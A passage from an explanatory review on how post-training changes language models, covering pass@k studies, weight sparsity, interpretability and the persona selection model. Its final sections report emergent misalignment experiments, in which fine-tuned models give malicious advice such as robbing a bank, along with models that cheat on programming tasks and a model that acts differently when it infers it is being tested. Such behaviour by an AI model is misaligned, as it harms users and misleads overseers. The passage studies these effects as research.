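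Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes results like these to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes a switch from reasoning to recalling memorized answers to particular layers of the network. The second paper's method partly assumes its conclusion, because it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But Shao and colleagues' own results also give some reason to suspect contamination. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, the weak and useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

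The effect also depends on the model family. Useless rewards usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. The revised paper warns that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. Correct rewards may do more than release old habits, because they contain information that random ones lack, and OLMo's improvement may have come from using it. Since much of the research on this question used Qwen models, some of the evidence for layering may reflect what Alibaba put into their pretraining. But Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern isn't confined to Qwen.

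### Guesses, rare successes and short training

One objection to pass@k is that a model with enough attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. Among the school maths problems that the base model solved in under 5 per cent of attempts, 24 out of 25 had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could guess without any working, they found sound solutions to five of the six hardest problems that they could judge clearly. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests.

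In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a much larger scale and reached a different conclusion. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had a small DeepSeek model judge the reasoning several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up as usual when only the answers counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 all the way to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have seen.

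On easier tests, the base model soon found sound solutions and the advantage became much less clear, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The result also depends on the judge, because a model that writes long solutions may be more likely to accept solutions that make every step explicit, a style that reinforcement learning encourages. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's hardest decisions by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The two groups' findings are compatible if the base model can reason soundly about most of the problems that the trained model solves, but does so too rarely on the hardest ones to succeed within 1,024 attempts.

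Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding a model only for correct answers tends to reinforce sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. For example, suppose a fifth of a model's attempts are sound, and that sound attempts reach the correct answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent. With the group-based rewards that DeepSeek used for R1, a sound attempt then has an average advantage of about +1.18 and an unsound one about −0.30. This explains how a reward based only on answers can improve reasoning. But a model that never reasons soundly would have no sound attempts to reinforce, so the theorem is compatible with layering. When the researchers repeated the training, many correct answers to easy practice problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps, so the mechanism is also imperfect in practice.

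A second objection is that k is always limited. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has about a 1 per cent chance of solving it in 1,024. If training then raised its success rate to one half, the curves would suggest a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem. The curves can also suggest that a model has lost an ability it still has. If its success rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent, pass@256 drops from 99 per cent to 12 per cent. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Pass@k therefore shows how likely a model is to solve a problem within a given number of attempts, but it can't identify a sharp boundary between what the model can and can't do.

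Most of these experiments also used short training on a single subject. Liu and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) trained for longer and argued that earlier studies had stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported gains in pass@k that persisted up to 1,024 attempts, particularly on recent programming problems. So if a few hundred steps of training do not widen a model's range, that is weak evidence about what longer and more varied training can do.

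### When researchers control the pretraining data

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data the company used to pretrain its Qwen models, so an ability that seems new after reinforcement learning might have been there before without showing up in tests. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating their own data and training small models on it from scratch.

Tsilivis et al. trained transformers to determine whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, using a mixture of short and long answers. For the string 10110, the short answer is "odd". The long answer is "odd, odd, even, odd, odd", which gives the result so far after each digit. Each step of the long answer is easy to learn from examples, but it is extremely hard for a neural network to learn to give the result for a 50-digit string directly.

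When a quarter of the training examples were long, models trained by next-token prediction did no better than chance if they always chose the most likely token, even after more than 10 million examples. The models had learned the long method, but when sampled they used it only a quarter of the time, as often as it appeared in their training text. The rest of the time they gave a short answer that was no better than a guess, so their accuracy when sampled was 62.5 per cent.

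The models needed long answers to make up more than a third of the data. Suppose a model has just written a first word that fits the first digit. All long answers begin with such a word, and so do half of the short ones, by coincidence. If a share $p$ of answers is long, continuing is more likely than stopping only when $p > (1-p)/2$, or $p > 1/3$.

Reinforcement learning then took accuracy from chance to 100 per cent within a few updates. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 25 are long and all correct, and 75 are short and about half correct. Training on the 62 or 63 correct answers raises the share of long ones to 40 per cent, already above the threshold. Each further round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones. In this idealized calculation, nine rounds would be enough to pass the threshold even if only one example in a thousand were long at the start.

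This experiment is an unusually clear case of layering, in which pretraining taught the method and the rewards made the model use it. When the researchers began reinforcement learning too early, the answers became longer but the models sometimes still failed, which suggests that the rewards could not make up for the missing method. The pretrained model performed badly partly because it predicted its data faithfully, giving short answers as often as they appeared there even though it could only guess at them.

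Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found conditions under which reinforcement learning appears to add new abilities. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

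On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, did raise pass@128. It rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are difficult but not yet impossible for the model.

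They also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Every pretraining example from this setting had only two operations. When the setting was absent or made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the model did not learn to solve problems there, even when reinforcement learning included them. When it made up 1 per cent, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations.

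This looks like composition, since the base model could perform each operation and reinforcement learning taught it to complete longer chains. But greater reliability on each operation could produce a similar result. If a model gets each operation right 70 per cent of the time, it has a 97 per cent chance of completing a 10-step problem at least once in 128 attempts, but only a 10 per cent chance of completing a 20-step problem. Raising its accuracy to 90 per cent per operation would make it almost certain to solve the 20-step problem within 128 attempts. The model would then solve problems it had rarely solved before, without learning a new way to combine steps. To distinguish this from composition, researchers would need to know whether the base model fails because it makes occasional errors on individual operations or because it loses track of long chains.

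Zhang and colleagues cite other 2025 experiments on combining skills, by groups led by Yuan and Sun, which found substantial gains on artificial tasks that pretraining had covered little. They argue that the opposing camps have mostly tested different things. Common maths and programming tests resemble material that base models have already seen plenty of, so pass@k has little room to improve. Researchers can design artificial tasks that go just beyond that material.

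Their results also can't be credited to just one of the two training objectives. A period of next-token prediction on problems near the limit of the model's ability, followed by reinforcement learning, gave results 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone with the same total computing. The choice of practice material may therefore matter as much as the choice between prediction and reward.

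### Small open models and frontier assistants

Wen and colleagues note that most studies have used models with no more than 32 billion weights, because reinforcement learning is expensive. Their own training run used 32 processors for just over two weeks, less than a tenth of the processor time DeepSeek spent on R1's reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning only triggers existing abilities, but they limit this suggestion to the amounts of computing used in open research. Developers of most frontier assistants don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison by sampling both versions.

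Reinforcement learning could add either less or more to larger models. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models gained less from useless rewards, and suggest that larger ones retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. If so, a frontier base model would already have even more of its assistant's abilities. But frontier developers can also train for longer, on more subjects and with increasingly difficult problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on an ordered sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Yue and colleagues found no such extension, but suggest that it might come from longer training and from tasks in which the model acts several times and sees the results. A program's error messages, for example, can give a model information that was not in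 its pretraining text, while a right-or-wrong reward gives it very little to learn from.

A sequence of problems could matter because each round of training changes what the model can attempt next. Suppose a hard task has three parts, and a base model completes the first part once in a hundred attempts. Once it does that part reliably, it completes the second part once in a hundred attempts, and later the third part at the same rate. The base model would complete all three about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 samples would almost certainly include no success. Three successive rounds of training could still make the model reliable at the whole task, with each round strengthening only something the model already did occasionally. In this way, long reinforcement learning could produce abilities that are new for every practical purpose.

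## Changes inside the network after pretraining

When reinforcement learning makes a model reliable at a task its base model almost never completed, researchers can't tell from the model's answers whether the cause is layering, composition or reshaping. If the developer releases the weights from before and after a training stage, they can look for the difference directly, most simply by comparing the two sets of weights number by number.

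### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of a range of public models before and after training on rewards or preferences, and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent were effectively unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 per cent of its base model's weights through more than 8,000 training steps, whereas instruction tuning typically left only 6 to 15 per cent of a model's weights unchanged. The changes from reward and preference training were spread over nearly every part of the network.

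The researchers then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. In one of two such experiments, the new model solved 72.2 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 69.8 per cent for the model from the first run, and the two models' weights agreed to within 0.0001. Updating the other weights therefore seems to have been largely unnecessary.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, at which one step moves a weight by about 0.000003. They found that about 99 per cent of weights received a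 nonzero update at each step, but about 99 per cent of stored values stayed the same. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates can add up, so more stored values change over a long run. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained entirely with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity again with a test designed for bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent of weights unchanged. The lowest figures came from a small model trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, in which about 60 per cent of the weights had changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the changes spread as training continues. Some of the sparsity in earlier studies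 may therefore be due to short training runs.

A comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that sparsity depends more on how familiar the training text is to the model than on whether the model learns from rewards or from prediction.

| Training | Answers it used | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The model's own correct answers | 91% |
| Next-token prediction | Answers from other sources | 7% |
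| Direct preference optimization | Answers similar to its earlier training | 81% |
| Direct preference optimization | Unfamiliar answers | under 8% |

The models and datasets differ between rows, so the table is not a controlled experiment. The pattern still makes sense, because a model that already assigns an answer a fairly high probability needs little adjustment to make it more likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in what models forget. Reinforcement learning taught models new tasks with little loss on unrelated tests, while instruction tuning to the same standard caused much larger losses. Training a model to predict its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. In a separate test, a model trained to imitate a reinforcement-trained one forgot no more than that model had. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement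 learning with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the successful distribution closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. In the joke example, the clean punchlines would keep their 2:1 odds. Training a model on its own text would then act as an implicit KL penalty, though real networks may not satisfy the assumptions.

### Small changes and shallow changes

A small change in the weights can have a large effect on what a network does. For example, strengthening a weak connection between a component that detects arithmetic errors and one that rewrites lines would alter very few weights but could give the model a new routine. Large changes can also have no effect. Zhu and colleagues rotated the internal coordinates of a network, which changes its weight matrices but not its outputs.

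The size of a weight change also poorly predicts how much a model forgets. In a small image classifier that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, some small changes caused forgetting and some large ones did not. Total weight change explained only 34 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task explained 96 per cent.

The location of a change may be more informative. A weight matrix amplifies some patterns of activity much more than others, and Zhu and colleagues call the most strongly amplified ones its principal directions. Reinforcement learning left these largely in place, while instruction tuning rotated them. Reinforcement learning worked badly when it could change only the weights most closely tied to the principal directions. When it could change only small weights away from those directions, the results were nearly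 the same as when it could change all the weights.

In five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. In one matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. After the network's coordinates were rotated, training no longer tended to change the same positions. The pretrained structure therefore seems to determine which weights later training changes. *Sparsity Curse* reports that separate reinforcement learning runs do not converge on shared directions of change. This is compatible with the overlap, because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts and with different signs.

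The preservation of the principal directions fits layering better than reshaping, but this evidence is indirect because a weakly amplified pattern can still strongly affect an answer. The changes are also not confined to a narrow part of the network's possible behaviour. In several models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to a typical matrix could not be reduced to a few independent patterns. Such complex changes may not be necessary, however. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which adding a single pattern of change to each matrix recovered 73 to 90 per cent of reasoning performance.

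### Features the two models share

Researchers can study what the changed weights do by examining the network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute at each token. They often describe an activation as a sum of features, which are directions that each correspond to something recognizable, such as sarcasm or a line of code. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features by rebuilding many activations, using only a few features for each.

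If a dictionary of features learned from a base model also reconstructs the activations of the assistant trained from it, the two models probably represent similar concepts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites several studies in which dictionaries transferred well in this way, though not perfectly. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't replace the network's concepts, but weaker evidence that the assistant uses them as before, because a dictionary would transfer just as well if post-training had linked old features into a new procedure. A base model's dictionary also has no entries for new features, so these could appear only as errors in the reconstructed activations.

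A crosscoder addresses this last problem by learning one dictionary from both models at once. For a given text, feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$, but it has a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $h$ is a model's activation, and the formulas leave out a constant for each model. If a feature's direction has length 2 in both the base model and the chat model, the models share the feature. If its length is 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the feature appears to be new.

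Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features that appear new after chat-tuning already exist in the base model. The original type of crosscoder is trained with a penalty for every active feature, equal to the feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, one for each model. If the base model represents a concept only faintly, including the base direction may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, in which case training sets that direction to zero.

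The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and a length of 2 in each model has a penalty of 4. Replacing it with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a length of 2, gives a penalty of 2 + 2, which is also 4. The penalty therefore does not favor the correct description, which is the single shared feature.

The researchers checked for both errors by measuring how much each supposedly chat-only feature helped rebuild the base model's activations. They ran this test on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had labelled as chat-only failed the test. A different crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features instead of penalizing their lengths, largely avoided the errors and found more features that were specific to the chat model. These included features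 for false information, personal questions, different reasons to refuse a request, and the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The researchers confirmed that such features help explain the difference between the two models' predictions.

Marks and colleagues estimate that under 1 per cent of the features in this experiment are new. They count these features as evidence against the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that an assistant is still essentially the pretrained predictor with a condition attached. A small share of features can have a large effect, since a feature that triggers refusal may determine everything the model writes afterwards. But it is unclear whether these features are wholly new or extend older ones. The experiment also covered only one layer of a small chat model, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of long reinforcement learning on checkable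 tasks.

### Earlier studies of circuits

A circuit is a group of connected components that together perform a particular task. Tracing a circuit in both a base model and its fine-tuned version can show whether the base model's circuit still works after fine-tuning, which a shared dictionary can't show.

Early studies found that fine-tuning usually preserved the mechanisms a model had learned in pretraining. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks whose solutions they understood. Abilities that seemed to disappear were usually still present beneath what they called a wrapper, a minimal change on top of the old mechanism, and a little further training could bring them back. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how a Llama model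 keeps track of which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on other tasks, such as arithmetic, did this better but used essentially the same circuit.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization to make GPT-2 less toxic. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words barely changed. The model learned to shift its activations slightly so that these parts didn't switch on, and the researchers could reverse the effect. If an assistant learns to keep its punchlines clean in the same way, the parts of its network that promote swearing are still there, but are bypassed.

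These results favour layering, but they come from small models and light training by current standards. Minder and colleagues cite all three among studies suggesting that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities, but they consider the evidence inconclusive because many of these studies examined one narrow circuit or a toy model. The choice of circuit may also have affected the results, since researchers who start from a circuit in the base model are more likely to find that it survived than to notice a new one elsewhere.

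People have also used circuits to argue about whether an assistant is still predicting. One argument is that when someone asks an assistant for a good restaurant, the active circuits concern restaurants and the neighbourhood, not what a helpful AI would probably say. Critics doubt that published work can yet show which kind of circuit is active. They add that even a pure predictor would have little reason to represent the fact that it was predicting, since that fact seldom helps predict the next words. The absence of such a representation would therefore be evidence against prediction as a proximate aim, but it would not show that the network had stopped working as a predictor.

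### Backtracking

Reasoning models are a harder test of layering because they often do things that base models seldom do, such as stopping partway through a solution, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for where this backtracking comes from in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions.

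They gave the base model solutions written by the reasoning model and recorded its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average across the solutions overall. The result was a direction that distinguished the moments before backtracking. Steering means adding such a direction to a model's activations while it writes.

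When the researchers steered the reasoning model with the direction from the base model, it backtracked much more often. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations was similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74) and increased backtracking about as much. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represented something that tends to precede backtracking, but only the reasoning model backtracked in response.

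The direction didn't work simply by making "Wait" a more likely word. Several other directions had much weaker effects, although random noise also produced some backtracking. But the direction was often present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and present the result as evidence that such representations exist, not as a full explanation of reasoning.

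The response to the direction could itself predate post-training or be new. Post-training may have connected an existing signal to an existing ability to change approach, which would be composition. If the base model had no usable mechanism for changing approach, post-training must also have built one. Failing to steer the base model doesn't settle this, because a different direction or layer might have worked.

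### Steering a base model through a solution

Venhoff and colleagues tried to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights. They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting up a calculation. For each category, they then trained a direction to push the base model towards what the reasoning model wrote.

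The two models then each predict the next token of a solution. If the predictions match, the program writes that token. If they differ, the program uses the reasoning model's activations to determine which category applies, adds the matching direction to the base model's activations, and writes the token the base model then produces. For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the program added a direction at only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

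The results on MATH-500 varied with the size of the model and with how its developers had trained it.

| Base model and its later training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
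| Qwen2.5-32B, imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of R1 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Across three sets of maths problems, steering recovered an average of 76 per cent of the gain for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 per cent for the others, but this appears to include QwQ-32B, which was trained with both reinforcement learning and distillation. The average for the four purely distilled models is about 8.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new steps.

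The base models always chose their most likely token, so less random sampling doesn't explain the improvement from steering. In tests on two of the reinforcement-trained models, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gain. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the trained directions with random ones made the base model worse than it was without steering.

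The average of 76 per cent overstates the case for larger models. On the two sets of competition problems, steering recovered about 93 per cent of the gain for the two smallest reinforcement-trained models, but only about 52 per cent for the 7- and 32-billion-weight models. Roughly half of the larger models' gain on harder problems is therefore still unexplained. Better steering directions might recover some of it, and some might depend on mechanisms that the base model lacks.

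The reasoning model also does more than determine when to intervene. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few directions, used on so few tokens, contain too little information to specify correct answers. But the program intervenes only where the two models disagree, so every intervention marks a token that the reasoning model would have written differently. In the doughnut problem, a base model's first choice for a digit was 8, while its chat version chose 6. Intervening at that token might change the digit and correct the total, even if the base model's own reasoning had not improved. This could help explain why randomly chosen categories still recovered some of the gain.

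Even without this help, knowing when to check a result may be a large part of reasoning well. A chess player who knows every tactic but never notices when to use one plays badly. Since the reasoning model supplied this judgement throughout, the experiment doesn't show how much of it the base model had. It must have some, because base models occasionally produce sound solutions from start to finish when researchers sample them many times.

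The difference between reinforcement learning and distillation is consistent with the weight studies and with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. Here again, training a network to predict another model's text seems to have changed it more than rewarding it for its own text. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may be worse at capturing what distilled models learn. Ward and colleagues also found that a distilled model used a representation from pretraining, so distillation must reuse at least some of what the model had already learned.

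### Sorting the evidence

The studies do not all support the same account, partly because they examined different kinds of training.

| Finding | Account it fits best | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning leaves many stored weights and most principal directions in place | Layering, weakly | A few changed weights can create an important new connection |
| Dictionaries transfer from base models to assistants | Layering or composition | Old features may feed new procedures |
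| Fine-tuned models keep or bypass old circuits | Layering | The models were small and researchers chose the circuits in advance |
| A reasoning model responds to a base-model signal by backtracking | Composition | The response itself may be new |
| Steering recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning | Composition | Half the gain on harder problems is missing for larger models |
| Steering recovers little of the gain from distillation | Reshaping, tentatively | The steering method may be at fault |
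| Some features exist only in the chat model | Reshaping | They may extend older features |

Composition describes Venhoff and colleagues' result better than layering does, because the base model carried out individual reasoning steps when pushed but needed another network to put them in order. The result is often used to argue for layering, since the steps themselves predate the later training. Which description fits depends on the problem, though. Where a base model sometimes finds the whole solution unaided, reinforcement learning may only have made an existing sequence of steps more reliable.

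Marks and colleagues say researchers understand very poorly how much post-training only draws out existing abilities. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes uncommon in their pretraining data, which suggests that later training adds little. In another, small pretrained models seemed to acquire abilities from scratch when trained on difficult chess puzzles. They also expect much larger post-training runs to make assistants less like their base models.

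They caution that the internal evidence as a whole may overstate the case for layering. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns from scratch afterwards. If so, researchers would find a disproportionate number of reused features.

The bias could be large. Suppose 20 per cent of an assistant's 1,000 features were new, and researchers could interpret half of the old features but only one in twenty of the new ones. They would identify 400 old features and 10 new ones, and might conclude that only 2.4 per cent were new. Crosscoders reduce this problem because they count features whether or not anyone can interpret them. But they can find only features that are directions active in a small share of the text, and a procedure learned through long reinforcement learning may not take that form. Researchers could look for signs of such procedures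 in the activity that their dictionaries fail to reconstruct, and in the improvement that steering fails to recover.

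## The assistant as a character learned in pretraining

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, is the most fully developed version of layering. It is meant to explain why an assistant behaves like a particular kind of speaker, helpful with both a tax form and a poem, which finding old features and circuits inside the assistant doesn't explain. It holds that pretraining teaches a network to represent many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant.

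In one example from Marks and colleagues, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this well, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, but nobody would conclude that the network wants the job. Marks and colleagues think that a model produces an assistant's answers in much the same way, by writing the Assistant as a character.

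They do not claim that the idea is new. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators that can produce many different characters. Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we understand what chatbots say as role play. In "the void" (2025), another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argued that developers had asked models to predict a kind of helpful AI that did not appear in the training text, which left the character badly underspecified until writing about real assistants began to fill it in.

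### Training as evidence about the speaker

In the persona selection model, a base model has a probability for each persona that might be answering a request. Each training example then counts as evidence. If $x_i$ is a request and $y_i$ the answer that training reinforces, the update is roughly

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{persona})$$

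Post-training makes personas that would have given the reinforced answers more probable and other personas less probable. This idea resembles the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, except that it concerns who is speaking and is meant less strictly. A range of possible Assistants remains after post-training, so a prompt can still change their relative probabilities. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a prompt full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can lead a model to comply with another.

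They also accept that post-training can teach new abilities. No persona in the pretraining text knew the format Claude uses to call software tools, so they say the network learns that the Assistant knows it. This makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any new ability could be redescribed as a new fact about the Assistant. Its more testable claim is that training a model to do one thing should also make it do other things the same sort of person would do.

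### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, someone who slips vulnerabilities into a user's program is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. On this account, fine-tuning makes such personas more probable, so the model also becomes more likely to say other things they would say.

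A critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Far more people write insecure code out of ignorance than out of malice, so a model that stayed friendly after training on insecure code would also have seemed to confirm the theory. Marks and colleagues argue that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, and that only the increase in malicious answers matters.

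A simple calculation illustrates how much the number of examples matters. Suppose that one possible speaker in a thousand is a saboteur who leaves a vulnerability in 90 per cent of programs, 20 per cent are careless programmers who do so in 30 per cent, and the rest are careful programmers who do so in 2 per cent.

| Insecure programs in a row | Saboteur | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 79.9% |
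| 1 | 1.2% | 78.0% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 54.9% | 45.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The critic is right about a single program, but enough insecure programs together outweigh the rarity of saboteurs. If the theory were literally true, however, the same calculation would make the saboteur a certainty after 6,000 examples, yet models fine-tuned on insecure code still answer most unrelated questions without malice. Perhaps the network also gives weight to a persona that writes bad code but is otherwise ordinary, or perhaps fine-tuning only loosely resembles updating on evidence.

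A related experiment is harder to explain either way after the fact. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Old bird names and a count of 38 states have little in common except the period in which people would have written them.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced Betley's result and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about cars, for instance, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be the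 loss of a learned habit of refusing.

Emergent misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for its own incorrect answers. Since a reward carries much less information than a written demonstration, they infer that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. In its reasoning, the trained model sometimes wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona or being "AntiGPT". But the misalignment took little training to undo. After fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. We would expect this if the helpful persona had become less probable without being erased, although a shallow new mechanism might be just as easy to remove.

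### When the prompt asks for bad behaviour

If emergent misalignment depends on what an answer reveals about the speaker, changing the request should change the result, because someone who writes insecure code when asked to is following instructions. Marks and colleagues report that models did not become broadly misaligned when researchers kept the same insecure answers but changed the prompts to ask for them, a technique called inoculation prompting. Anthropic's shorter account of the theory, the *persona selection model*, describes a similar remedy for models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and compares it to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

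Inoculated models still learn the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The models showed no emergent misalignment under an ordinary prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" readily brought it out. This fits the persona account, because the training taught the model how an evil assistant behaves but gave no evidence that the usual assistant is evil.

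Prompts that merely mentioned code, including "You write secure code", also brought out some misalignment. That description doesn't obviously fit an evil character. The simplest explanation is probably that the models had partly associated the behaviour with prompts like those in training, and such an association needn't involve a character.

### Reading about the assistant

A model can also learn how an assistant behaves from descriptions, without seeing examples of the behavior. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. In another study, developers' documents described a Llama Nemotron model that adds type hints to Python code only when it is being tested. After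 training on such documents, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being tested.

These results are difficult to explain if an assistant is just a collection of habits reinforced in conversations, since there were no such conversations. The network must have connected a third-person description with first-person answers, as it would have to when continuing a story about a character it had read about.

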